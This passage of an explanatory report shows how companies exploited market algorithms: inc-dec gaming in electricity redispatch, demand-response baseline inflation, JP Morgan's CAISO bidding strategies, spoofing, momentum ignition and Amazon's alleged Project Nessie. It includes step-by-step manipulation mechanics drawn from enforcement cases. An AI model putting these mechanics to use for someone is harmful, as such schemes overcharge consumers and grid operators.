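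3. The owner buys its 100 MW back at $20, which costs $2,000.

The owner keeps $3,000 and burns no fuel. Traders call this *inc-dec* (increase-decrease) *gaming* because the owner increases the plant's schedule in one market to decrease it in the next.

A plant that has sold its power keeps the day-ahead payment even if the operator lets it off running. If the plant would really have run, the release saves it fuel and is worth paying the operator for. The gas plant gets the same release at a price meant for plants with much lower costs.

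The money comes from the operator and ultimately from consumers. Suppose the gas plant's offer pushed out a plant on the other side of the line that would have sold the same 100 MW at $50. The operator has to bring that plant back, which costs at least $5,000, and has only the gas plant's $2,000 to put towards it. That leaves the operator short by at least the $3,000 that the gas plant made in profit.

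The day-ahead auction minimises a metric, the cost of the accepted offers, but its goal is the cheapest power that the grid can deliver. The metric leaves out the line's limited capacity, and the owner exploits this with an offer that looks good only because of the omission. The owner also helps to create the shortage of line capacity that it is paid to relieve. *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022) notes that in the Italian market, a unit's own day-ahead offer helps to determine how much redispatch the operator needs from it.

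A power company can also play a version of this game on the other side of the line. If the operator is bound to need its plant, the company can keep the plant out of the day-ahead market and wait for the higher redispatch price. Holmberg cites reports that owners of critical plants in Britain announced shutdowns several hours before the operator would need the plants. Some of the plants could not restart until they had cooled down, so the operator had to pay to keep them running the whole time.

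### What inc-dec gaming requires

The gas plant's decision does not change either price, so even a small company can sell at $50 and buy back at $20. Hirth and Schlecht (2020) formalise this argument in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*. They model a single zone with a local redispatch market and find the strategies that no producer would want to change. In their model, producers bid strategically, make congestion worse and collect windfall profits even under perfect competition. Holmberg finds the same in a model where each producer is too small to affect any price.

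The owner does need to forecast congestion. If the line has spare capacity and the plant has to run, the owner spends $70 for every $50 it earns and loses $2,000. Since it gains $3,000 when the line is full, the strategy is profitable on average if the chance of congestion is above 40%. The Council of European Energy Regulators' *Redispatching Arrangements in Europe against the Background of the Clean Energy Package* (2021) accordingly treats unpredictable congestion as a precondition for a safe redispatch market.

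But the forecast doesn't have to be perfect. *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets* (2026) adds uncertainty to the earlier models, so companies don't know their rivals' costs or the exact limits of the grid. Gaming is still rational, even when competition is strong.

The other requirement is that the operator pays for redispatch according to bids. Germany and Austria use estimated costs instead. Under their rule, the gas plant would sell at $50 per megawatt-hour, then have to pay back the $70 it saved on fuel, losing $2,000 in total. This rule prevents the profit only if the regulator knows the plant's real cost. CEER warns that data for checking the costs companies submit are very hard to obtain, and a plant that could convince the regulator its cost was $20 would again make $3,000.

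Hirth and Schlecht attribute the whole problem to combining a zonal market with a local one, since a company in either market alone would have no second market to trade against. The combination also rewards companies for building in the wrong place, because a plant behind a full transmission line can earn money from power that nobody can use.

### Where it has happened

The game was first recorded in the United States, in the PJM market centred on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, and then in California. Both markets had zonal prices at the time. Holmberg writes that American markets moved to nodal pricing in large part to stop the game, and that it now occurs mainly in Europe.

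The best-measured case is Scotland, whose electricity market merged with that of England and Wales in 2005. The lines across the border then became the worst bottleneck in the British grid. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found that Scottish generators were overcharging during bottlenecks and in some cases causing or worsening them. Palovic and colleagues report that Ofgem nevertheless thought the generators were unlikely to be found in breach of competition law. Manheim's word "legally" would therefore fit them much better than it fits Enron. In 2012 Ofgem closed the legal gap by adding a new condition to generators' licences.

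More recent British cases involve wind farms. In 2020 the operator had to turn away 18% of the wind power produced in Scotland. According to a Bloomberg estimate that Holmberg cites, some wind farms overstate their expected output and then collect money for not producing it, which costs consumers about £100 million a year. Unlike the gas plant, which could have delivered its 100 MW, these wind farms could not have produced the extra megawatts they claimed, so this is gaming by false data.

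Bloomberg estimated that producers in Italy earned premiums of about €800 million a year from redispatch. Redispatch was especially lucrative in the spring of 2020, when demand fell during the COVID lockdown and few conventional plants were running, but the operator needed such plants to keep the grid stable. Holmberg reports an estimate that redispatch costs rose by 79% compared with earlier years, while day-ahead prices fell by 45%. Only part of the extra cost came from inc-dec gaming, since some plants were scarce enough to charge high prices without it.

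### Is market power the bigger problem?

The gas plant made $3,000 by accepting the real-time price. If it were the only plant that could relieve the line, it could set that price itself. Instead of paying for its release, it might demand $100 per megawatt-hour to stay off. It would then keep its $5,000 from the day before and collect another $10,000.

Palovic and colleagues argue that most of the damage comes from local market power. They reviewed the cases usually cited as warnings about inc-dec gaming and found that regulators had nearly always complained about a lack of local competition. In California, inc-dec gaming occurred only alongside market power. They found proof of gaming without market power only in Britain. For 2008 and 2009, Ofgem estimated that generators' use of market power there, at the Scottish border, cost £106 million to £115 million and inc-dec gaming £19 million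 to £36 million. By these figures, gaming made up between a seventh and a quarter of the total.

Their other main example is the border between Denmark and Germany. In 2017 the two grid operators there warned that traders had become good at predicting when the operators would have to intervene. But the operators estimated that gaming accounted for only 30 to 50 of the 1,598 gigawatt-hours involved in their 2018 interventions, or 2% to 3%.

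This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Danish estimate covers only consumers, because the operators had no suitable data on generators. Nobody split California's costs between the two problems, so we can't tell from them which was larger. The only remaining evidence is one regulator's estimate for one border over two years, in a region where two companies owned so many of the plants that market power was bound to dominate.

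Hirth and colleagues forecast for the German government in 2019 that a redispatch market would raise the volume of redispatch in Germany by 300% to 700%. The government kept its cost-based system. It wrote in its published plan that companies that exploited price differences between the wholesale and redispatch markets would be acting rationally, and that competition law could not be used against them. Germany never tried the market, so nobody knows whether the forecast was right.

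The record best fits CEER's position that gaming and market power are distinct problems but reinforce each other. A small plant can game the market, but gaming is worth far more to a plant that the grid operator can't do without. In the models, a market can still be gamed when no single company is large enough to move prices.

### Consumers who inflate their baselines

Large consumers can do this too. A factory on the crowded side of a line can buy more power day-ahead than it needs and sell the rest back at the higher real-time price. Holmberg expects more of this as industry becomes more flexible and intermediaries bundle small consumers together.

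A related trick exploits *demand response*, in which an operator pays consumers to use less power than they otherwise would. The operator cannot observe what a consumer would have used, so it estimates this *baseline* from the consumer's past consumption. The operator's goal is a real reduction, and its metric is the baseline minus the meter reading. A consumer can raise the metric without reducing anything by using more power on the days that set the baseline.

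The industrial gas company Linde did this for almost five years at an air-separation plant in Indiana that can draw up to 330 MW, according to the facts it accepted in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024). The grid operator, MISO, calculated the plant's baseline from certain days within the previous 45, normally leaving out days on which it had accepted an offer from Linde to cut consumption. Linde worked out that seven days of heavy use without any offers would set its baseline for the following 38 days. On those 38 days it ran the plant at a lower level that it had already planned, and MISO paid it the locational marginal price for the difference between the baseline and actual use.

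For example, suppose a factory that normally uses 100 MW raises its use to 130 MW for a week. At a constant price of $30 per megawatt-hour, the extra power costs $151,200. The factory then returns to its usual 100 MW for 38 days and collects $820,800 for a "reduction" of 30 MW around the clock.

From 2020 Linde went further by running some equipment only to use more electricity and venting the gases it had just distilled back into the air. Every meter reading was accurate and the baseline followed MISO's formula, so this is a much purer example of adversarial Goodhart than Enron's phony import.

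Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a penalty of $10.5 million. The local utility, which had handled the offers and taken a share, agreed to return $7.7 million. FERC's enforcement staff relied on a rule that participants must respond to the operator's instructions, because they could not object to the calculations. They concluded that Linde had broken the rule by never going below the level it had already planned. Linde and the utility neither admitted nor denied a violation.

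A company can do the same without using any extra power. FERC's staff alleged that the company Lincoln switched off its own generators while the operator was measuring its baseline and drew the power from the grid instead (FERC, 2020). This made Lincoln's normal purchases look larger than they were, so it could later claim a reduction just by switching the generators back on. In another demand-response case, Big River Steel agreed in August 2023 to return $15.9 million and pay a $6 million penalty, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2023*.

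The sums at stake have since grown. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. FERC found that they had collected payments for an energy efficiency project that did not cause anyone to use less energy. The case is still pending. If the penalty stands, it will be almost four-fifths as large as FERC's running total of civil penalties since 2007, which is about $916 million.

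## How did JP Morgan's bids exploit the software of two power markets?

When JP Morgan took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several gas-fired power plants in southern California. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and running them usually cost more than the day-ahead market price of $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. JP Morgan owed about $170 million a year in rent for them whether they ran or not. It had sublet them all to a utility, but four were due back in January 2011. Partly to gain experience, the bank rented two other units, at Huntington Beach, from January 2010. For eight months it tried various ways of bidding them into the market, but the grid operator seldom ran them and they lost money.

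In September 2010 a new way of bidding made the two units very profitable. The details come mainly from a settlement that FERC approved in July 2013, in which the bank's energy-trading subsidiary admitted the facts about its bids.

### Why operators top up a plant's revenue

A plant's offer to the California grid operator, CAISO, has three parts: a price for starting up, a price for running at the lowest output the plant can sustain, and a price for each megawatt-hour above that minimum. The software weighs all three when it chooses plants, but only the third can set the locational marginal price. A plant can therefore be part of the cheapest dispatch and still lose money at the market price. It may also have to run through several hours of low prices to be available for an hour of high prices.

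If a plant earns less in the market over a day than it bid for that day's running, CAISO pays it the difference, called a *make-whole payment*. For example, if a plant asks $5,000 for 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the market price is $30 per MWh, it earns $1,500 from the market and CAISO pays the remaining $3,500. CAISO explained in *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) that without such payments, owners would probably add their fixed costs to their energy offers. The market price would then no longer show what one more megawatt-hour costs.

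The payment covers the plant's bid, which can be higher than its costs. CAISO let owners bid up to twice the estimated cost of running at minimum output, to allow for expenses the estimate missed.

### Strategy A, step by step

FERC calls the bank's first scheme Strategy A. One Huntington Beach unit had a minimum output of 91 MW and a maximum of about 225 MW, and the scheme worked as follows:

1. The bank asked $8,199 an hour for the minimum output. That is about $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the estimated cost.
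2. For everything above the minimum it offered −$30 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price CAISO allowed. In other words, it offered to pay CAISO to take the power.
3. The software gave the unit a large schedule for the next day.
4. In the real-time market, the bank bid to buy back everything above the minimum, at about 120% of the day-ahead price. This was usually just above the real-time price, so the software often accepted and cut the unit to its minimum.
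5. CAISO topped up the unit's revenue to cover the $90 price for the minimum output.

The software accepted the offer because it looked cheap on average. At full output, the unit's 225 MWh would cost $8,199 − (134 × $30) = $4,179, or about $19 per megawatt-hour. The same amount of power would cost $7,200 at a market price of $32, so by the software's metric, running the unit saved about $3,000 an hour. If the bank had offered all the power at its cost of about $45 per megawatt-hour, the software would normally have rejected the offer.

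The negative offer cost the bank very little, because CAISO still paid it the day-ahead price, which was almost always positive. The bank sold 134 MW and bought them back, both at roughly the market price. The software had counted a discount of $4,020 an hour on power that the unit never produced, and CAISO was left with the expensive 91 MW.

### An error in the formula

Even a correct top-up would have paid the bank twice its costs, but an error in CAISO's formula made the scheme even more profitable. Mark Rothleder, a director at CAISO, used a hypothetical plant to explain the error in testimony. The plant has a minimum output of 100 MW and a maximum of 400 MW. Its owner offers the minimum output for $10,000 an hour, though it costs $5,000 to produce, and the rest at −$30 per megawatt-hour. The price is $35 per megawatt-hour in both markets, and the owner bids $40 to buy the power back.

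The plant sells 400 MW for $14,000 and buys back 300 MW for $10,500, which leaves $3,500. Raising that to the $10,000 bid should take no more than $6,500. But CAISO multiplied the plant's day-ahead revenue by the share of its schedule above the minimum that it had delivered:

(metered output − minimum) / (scheduled output − minimum) = (100 − 100) / (400 − 100) = 0

The formula therefore counted none of the $14,000. It did deduct $1,500, because the plant had bought back 300 MW for $5 less than it had bid, and the top-up came to $8,500. The plant received $12,000 in all and made a profit of $7,000. At market rates it would have lost $1,500. (Rothleder says the plant was paid $22,500, but that leaves out the $10,500 it spent on buying power back.)

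The same zero also removed the negative offers from the plant's bid. The software had chosen the plant as if it cost $1,000 an hour ($10,000 minus 300 × $30), but CAISO used the full $10,000 to calculate the top-up.

The $1,500 deduction shows why the bank kept its buy-back bids close to the expected price. A bid of $999 would have made a cut to minimum output much more likely, but the deduction would have been $289,200 and wiped out the top-up. If the bid had been too low and the real-time price had risen above it, the plant would have had to produce all 400 MW. It would have lost $6,000 in that hour, assuming that each megawatt-hour cost $50 to make. Rothleder found that owners could afford some bad guesses because the top-ups were so large.

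CAISO had introduced this calculation as a safeguard. In 2006 FERC told it to pay top-ups only for energy that plants delivered. Simulations then showed that some plants could raise their top-ups by disobeying real-time instructions, so CAISO applied the delivered share to revenue as well as costs. Rothleder conceded that CAISO should not always have applied it to day-ahead revenue.

### What Strategy A earned

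| | One unit, 22 September 2010 | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue after buy-backs | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Gas and other operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Loss at market rates | $34,605 | $7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

In October 2010 the traders sent executives a spreadsheet projecting that the bank's California plants could make a profit of $1.5 to $2.0 billion, after rent and fuel, if similar bids kept working until 2018. The settlement calls this a "blue sky" estimate and adds that the bank would have owed more than $1.5 billion in rent and other fixed costs if the plants had earned nothing. The projection also assumed that CAISO would keep responding to the same bids in the same way for eight years, but CAISO asked to change the rule after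 five months.

CAISO estimated that this way of bidding led to about $57 million in overpayments between August 2010 and February 2011, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011). That was 43% of all its make-whole payments in those months, though small compared with a $9 billion market. Rothleder was more worried that other plants would copy the bidding. If many plants bid like the one in his example, the day-ahead price would fall towards $2.50 and no longer reflect what power costs to produce.

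### How the bank learned what the software would do

CAISO published the top-up formula in a manual on its website, so the bank could look it up. The traders knew about the delivered share and what happened when it fell to zero. One of them had joined from a Californian utility in July 2010, two months before Strategy A began. According to Martens (2014), who quotes an exhibit from a US Senate investigation, this trader told JP Morgan in his résumé that he had "identified a flaw" in the state's make-whole mechanism.

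The software's choices also depended on other companies' offers, which the bank couldn't see. But every day the bank received a report of which of its plants the software had scheduled, for how much power and at what price. It could submit an unusual bid, read the result the next day and adjust. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that this testing let the bank accurately predict, in most cases, what the software would award it. The bank only needed to learn how the software responded to its own bids, not reproduce the whole optimisation.

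In January 2011 the bank offered power from two Californian plants at any price in every third hour and at $73 to $98 per megawatt-hour in the other hours. Power plants can only change their output gradually, so the software kept the plants running in the expensive hours too, and CAISO paid the bank's price. A similar test in the Midwest failed in February, when the bank alternated its bids between about $10 and as much as $178 from hour to hour. MISO, the operator there, did not pay top-ups for hours when a plant was only moving between output levels, and the bank lost $139,000 that day, slightly more than it had made from a single unit on 22 September.

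### A plan that ended at midnight

From April 2011 the bank used what FERC calls Strategy D, which exploited the fact that CAISO's software planned each day separately. The bank offered power at −$30 per megawatt-hour for the last hours of one day, and the software scheduled the bank's plants at high output until midnight. The bank then submitted its offers for the next day, asking $999 for the hours from midnight to 2 a.m. The plants couldn't drop to minimum output at once, so the software had to schedule them during those hours as they ramped down. CAISO paid $999 for this power when the market price was about $12.

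Suppose a plant is still producing 67 MW above its minimum in the first hour after midnight. At the market price that power is worth $804, but the bank would receive about $67,000 for it.

To collect, the bank needed a plant to be above its minimum output at midnight, the opposite of what it had needed in Strategy A. Otherwise the delivered share would have been zero and the $999 offers would not have counted. *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (CAISO, 2011) describes how plants first raised their real output in the last two hours of the day. CAISO told the regulator that the practice added more than $100,000 a day in top-ups for several individual units, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011).

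Between 1 April and 18 June, the bank took in about $23 million from market sales and special dispatch payments in California and spent about $29 million on fuel and other operating costs. It also received about $26 million in top-ups, so it made a profit of about $20 million before rent.

CAISO pointed out that software with a longer horizon would have counted the cost of the $999 hours and begun lowering the plants' output before midnight. But owners would also have had to commit to their prices earlier, because the bank submitted its $999 offers only after CAISO had fixed the first day's schedule.

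### When human operators stepped in

The bank had tried a version of the midnight scheme in Michigan in October 2010. On a Friday it sent MISO offers for a plant there for the next three days, with a minimum running time of four hours and low prices late each day. On Saturday afternoon the traders learned that the software had scheduled the plant for the last four hours of Sunday. They changed Monday's offers, raising the minimum running time to 20 hours and the price for the first 14 hours from $80 to $1,000.

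Since the plant would already have run for four hours by midnight on Sunday, the software would have kept it on for another 16 hours to reach 20. The bank would have collected about $2.5 million in top-ups for $123,000 worth of gas. A human operator at MISO noticed and overrode the software.

The new running time was also false, because the plant needed only four hours. In Manheim's terms, this makes the Michigan scheme partly input spoofing.

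Operators in California were in a worse position. In April 2011 the bank offered reserve services at $1. These services require a plant to stay ready to adjust its output quickly, which it can do only when running well above its minimum. The bank won the contracts, then bid $999 in the real-time market to buy back the plants' energy, so the software cut them to minimum output. The operators then had to order the plants back up by hand to make the reserves available, and the rules required CAISO to pay the bank's $999 price.

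Such manual orders cost CAISO almost $5.3 million in 24 hours of operation spread over five days. The MISO operator could refuse a strange schedule, but the Californian operators needed the reserves and had little choice, so their response was as predictable as the software's.

### New rules, new strategies

The two grid operators filed five rule changes in response to the bank's bids:

| Filed | Market | Change |
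|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | California | Count all of a plant's day-ahead revenue when it is cut back in real time |
| May 2011 | California | Require an energy schedule from plants that volunteer for one kind of reserve |
| May 2011 | Midwest | Revise a top-up that grew with the size of the buy-back |
| June 2011 | California | Count negative offers in full, stop top-ups for the descent after midnight, and limit some payments for manual orders |
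| August 2012 | California | Limit more payments for manual orders |

CAISO's staff reviewed a wide range of scenarios before filing the first change, but the change fixed only half of the error. The formula now counted all of a plant's revenue but still ignored its negative offers. The suspect bidding stopped for about ten days, then resumed on 1 April with modified bids, which brought in little extra at first. By mid-April plants had begun using the midnight scheme, and by June CAISO could see that someone was refining the bids to make the profit more reliable.

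In the June filing, CAISO also tried to block a trick that it said it had not yet observed. A plant could use fixed schedules to force the software to accept expensive power in the hours between them. FERC later found that the bank had already used this trick in January without CAISO noticing.

The June change was narrow enough to do honest companies little harm. CAISO calculated that the new rule on top-ups for changing output would have cost nine generating units a total of $88,000 in 2010. But the software still planned one day at a time after the change.

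From July 2011 the bank based its bids on its costs while it considered other strategies. In March 2012 it began exploiting the hours around midnight again, this time with plants that had to run for at least 24 hours once started. It bid −$30 for the last three hours of a day, and the software often then kept the plants on for another 21 hours at minimum output, for which CAISO paid twice the estimated cost. The June rule had dealt with plants that could not slow down quickly, not with plants that had to stay on.

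FERC's staff counted 12 strategies, 10 of which began while they were investigating. The first two were Strategy A and the Michigan attempt, so the earliest of the other 10 must have begun in January 2011, several months before FERC ordered a formal investigation that August. It is unclear when the bank learned of FERC's inquiry, but CAISO's market monitor was questioning the traders by phone in March and April 2011. At least the midnight scheme, the reserve scheme and the 2012 strategies began after that questioning had started.

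CAISO estimates in *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) that limits on payments for manual orders prevented $227 million in excess costs in 2012, almost all of it from JP Morgan's plants.

### The settlement and the objection to it

In July 2013 the bank agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It neither admitted nor denied breaking any rule. The Los Angeles Times article *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million* quotes the head of a consumer group, who said this felt almost like "the cost of doing business". If the $125 million was the bank's whole gain, the schemes would have made money on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 30%.

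The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised a different objection in *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, noting that the bids appeared to follow CAISO's rules and that the top-up formulas were "entirely objective". CAISO itself had written that its rules permitted both the negative offers and the high price for minimum output. Another firm, Husch Blackwell, pointed out in *Another Shoe Drops as FERC Settles J.P. Morgan Investigation* that FERC's staff found manipulation in all 12 strategies, although the only breach of a market's written rules they identified was the false running time in Michigan.

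FERC answered that a scheme can be manipulative without breaking a specific rule, since no list of forbidden tricks could be complete. Its staff called the scheme fraudulent because the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software.

The term "input spoofing" fits some of the bank's strategies better than others. A running time of 20 hours is plainly false for a plant that needs only four. An offer of −$30 is harder to call false, because CAISO did not require such offers to match costs and the bank was bound by them. If the market price had fallen to −$20, the bank would have had to pay $20 for each megawatt-hour it had sold. Strategy A is therefore closer to what Manheim calls adversarial optimisation than to input spoofing.

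The case against Strategy A rests on the bank's purpose. The bids lost money at market rates, and Rothleder did not believe that in most instances they would have made economic sense without the top-ups. When the market monitor asked about the bids, the traders said they wanted CAISO to pick the plants and wanted to respond to the real-time market, but did not mention the top-ups. But a January 2011 presentation to executives had reported that a new "asset optimization strategy" at Huntington Beach had brought in $24 million in top-ups in four months.

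## Where have trading and pricing programs exploited one another?

At JP Morgan, people studied the grid software and chose the bids. In financial markets and online shops, the manipulator is often a program too. The programs it exploits use other people's prices and orders as information, so someone who knows how such a program reacts can supply a price or an order that produces the reaction they want.

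### Momentum ignition: starting a trend with real trades

A trend-following program buys when a price has been rising and sells when it has been falling. Its goal is profit, and its metric is the recent price movement, which it uses to predict the next one. In momentum ignition, a trader buys enough to start a rise, waits for trend-following programs to start buying, and sells to them at the higher price.

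The programs can be predictable. *Get Real* (2019), a study of simulated markets, includes traders that compare the average of the past 20 prices with the average of the past 50. They buy if the 20-price average is higher and sell otherwise.

Suppose a share has stood at $100.00 for a long time, and a manipulator's purchase lifts the next price to $100.10. The average of the past 20 prices is now $100.005, above the 50-price average of $100.002, so the programs buy. Even if the price fell straight back to $100.00, the shorter average would stay higher for 20 observations. The $100.10 price would then drop out of the shorter average but remain in the longer one, which would be higher for another 30. The manipulator can therefore foresee that one trade will cause 20 rounds of buying followed by 30 rounds of selling.

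The manipulator profits because the programs' own purchases push the price up further. For example, the manipulator might buy 10,000 shares at an average of $100.05. If the programs then drive the price to $100.50 and the manipulator sells to them at an average of $100.40, it makes $3,500. If no program followed, selling the shares would push the price back down, and the manipulator would lose money on trading costs.

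This is the pure case of adversarial Goodhart, because the trades are real. The programs make a causal mistake by treating all price rises alike. Rising prices may tend to keep rising when news is driving them, but a rise that someone caused by buying is no evidence that another will follow.

The theory of momentum ignition is stronger than the evidence that it happens. Manheim says sophisticated traders can do it but names no proven case. Proof would be difficult because an investor who buys 10,000 shares and then changes their mind leaves the same trading record as a manipulator. As with JP Morgan's Strategy A, the case would depend on the trader's purpose.

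### Spoofing: orders meant to be cancelled

An exchange's *order book* lists the orders waiting to trade. If buyers are waiting for far more shares than sellers are offering, the price will probably rise soon, so some programs buy when they detect such an imbalance. These programs use the imbalance as their metric, and a trader can change it without trading.

A spoofer trying to sell places a small genuine sell order and, at the same time, a much larger buy order that it intends to cancel. Suppose the lowest asking price is $100.01. The spoofer offers 100 shares at $100.06 and enters a decoy order to buy 5,000 shares a little below the market price. Trading programs react to the apparent demand by buying, which raises the price. The spoofer then sells its 100 shares for $5 more in total than it would have received at $100.01, and cancels the decoy.

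The spoofer risks having somebody accept the decoy. It would then own 5,000 shares it never wanted, and if it lost two cents a share selling them, the accident would cost $100. It would need 20 successful spoofs to recover that. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) models this trade-off, and its spoofer stays out of the market when the expected loss on the decoy is too large compared with the expected gain. Placing the decoy further from the market price makes an accident less likely, but a program may give a distant order less weight.

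*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested the tactic in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred made random bids around a private valuation, and 500 traded whenever the market price differed from their own valuation. Only 10 used the order book to predict short-term price moves. Each version of the spoofing strategy ran for 20 simulated days. For comparison, the simulation also ran for 200 days without spoofing, and the spoofing program had an "honest" mode that left out the decoys.

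The order-book programs lost money to spoofing whatever the exact settings. Their losses grew with the size of the decoy, up to a limit. Smaller decoys drew a weaker response and earned the spoofer less.

In the simulation, a spoofer can make money even when only about 1% of traders can be fooled. But we can't infer from this how common or profitable spoofing is in real markets. The study's purpose was to train a trading program not to spoof, which required a market where spoofing was profitable.

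The spoofer could honour the decoy order if someone accepted it, as JP Morgan could with its offers of −$30. The order counts as input spoofing because the spoofer plans to withdraw it before anyone accepts it. Traders can also mislead programs by hiding real trades, for example in private venues known as dark pools. Manheim classes this as input filtering.

### The biology book that cost $23 million

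Online shops also set prices by formula. In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched two sellers' prices for the book for about a week and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

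Profnath had an obvious reason to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have the book and relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy, so it charged enough to cover that and leave a profit.

Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) every day, so it doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 would take about 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

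Manheim uses this case as an example of accidental steering. Neither seller exploited the other, and neither was likely to find a buyer at those prices. But Eisen and his colleagues did start thinking about how to profit from being able to predict a competitor's price to five significant digits. Manheim mentions that readers of Eisen's blog suggested using such rules to get a discount. A buyer could list a copy of the book for $10, wait for profnath's rule to cut its price to $9.98, and order profnath's copy. Manheim treats this as input spoofing, presumably because the buyer doesn't really want to sell for $10.

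### Facing a rival that always matches

Many more sellers now use such software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a count of more than 130 companies offering pricing algorithms in 2021. Some candidate methods come from online optimisation, where a program typically learns by trial and error in an environment that is random but does not react to its actions. Competitors do change their prices in response, so a program that doesn't account for this relies on a false assumption.

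A small calculation shows what a seller can gain from knowing its rival's pricing rule. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $20 each. At a price of *p* dollars, shoppers buy 100 − *p* units a day. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split equally if the prices match. If both shops keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about $20 and neither makes a profit.

Now suppose the first shop knows that the second uses a program that always matches its price. The first shop then sets the price for both, and its daily profit is (*p* − 20) × (100 − *p*) / 2. This is highest at *p* = 60, where each shop sells 20 units and makes $800. If the second shop's program undercut by one cent instead, the first would sell nothing at $60. So the first shop needs to know whether its rival matches or undercuts before raising its price.

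The matching shop is a victim only in the sense that someone else is using its decision rule. It also makes $800 a day, which the shoppers pay. The agency with the loose filter similarly used the hiring firm without harming it, but here the matching shop profits.

A seller therefore has little reason to give up a matching rule. In the experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants designed pricing programs that they could not change after submitting them. One version of the instructions recommended starting with a high price and then copying the other player, described this strategy as "simple but effective", and offered a ready-made rule that followed it.

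### Project Nessie

In a joint complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and a group of states accuse Amazon of doing on a huge scale what the first shop does in the calculation (FTC, 2023). A court has yet to decide whether their allegations are true.

The FTC alleges that in the early 2010s Amazon began testing whether other online stores' programs followed its prices, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". Amazon then built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to predict how likely the cheapest rival for each product was to follow an increase. Amazon raised its price where the rival was likely to follow, and kept the higher price if the rival did.

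In Goodhart terms, the rivals' programs optimised for matching Amazon's prices, presumably as a proxy for profit. Amazon predicted which of them would follow its price increases.

The rivals often took some time to react, and until they did, Amazon charged more than at least one of them. The FTC says Amazon thought the risk worth taking if rivals followed at least 20% of the time. A simple example shows how this seemingly low threshold could make sense. Suppose an item costs Amazon $17, and Amazon sells 100 units a day at $20, then raises the price to $22.

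| | Units sold per day | Revenue per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stores at $20 | 100 | $2,000 | $300 |
| Amazon at $22, rival still at $20 | 40 | $880 | $200 |
| Both stores at $22 | 80 | $1,760 | $400 |

Amazon waits two days for the rival to follow, which costs it $200 in profit. If the rival hasn't followed by then, Amazon goes back to $20. If the rival has followed and the new price lasts another 10 days, Amazon gains $1,000, or $800 after subtracting the $200. A success gains four times what a failure loses, so Amazon breaks even if one increase in five succeeds.

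In the bottom row, Amazon's unit sales and revenue fall while its profit rises. The FTC says this also happened in 2015, when Nessie reduced Amazon's revenue but added $363 million to its profit. According to the FTC, Amazon put the gain at $334 million for 2018 and more than $1 billion for 2016 to 2018. These sums exclude whatever shoppers overpaid at stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

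Amazon allegedly paused Nessie during the holiday season and its Prime Day sales, when the media paid more attention to prices, and ran it more widely afterwards to make up for lost profit. In April 2018 alone, it used Nessie to set the prices of more than 8 million items, which customers bought for a total of almost $194 million. It paused the project in 2019. In January 2022, a senior executive asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie" again, perhaps with new targeting.

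Amazon's spokesman Tim Doyle said that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, as Bartz and Shepardson reported. He said the tool was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from producing prices that were too low to sustain, and that Amazon dropped it several years ago.

The two accounts could describe the same algorithm. If two stores each match the other's lower price, one unusually low price can persist because neither store wants to raise its price first. A program that raises the price and waits for the other store to follow would end the standoff. The dispute is about where the prices started. The FTC alleges that Amazon was already making a profit on these products. If so, preventing unsustainable prices would be a poor explanation for the algorithm. But a profitable price can still be lower than it was before the matching began, so the internal records on how Amazon chose its targets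 will matter a good deal.

The FTC alleges that Nessie was an unfair method of competition. It accuses Amazon of manipulating rivals' programs into matching its price increases, so the claim doesn't depend on any agreement between the stores.

Judge John Chun let the FTC's case against Amazon go ahead in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. New Jersey and Pennsylvania lost their claims over the "price hike project" for good in March 2025, according to Law360. On 16 October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to dismiss part of what remained, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. Replies on the final pretrial requests are due on 23 December, and Chun is to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). A judge in California has called the planned January start of another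 trial against Amazon unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the FTC's trial must move as well.

### Baiting cryptocurrency bots

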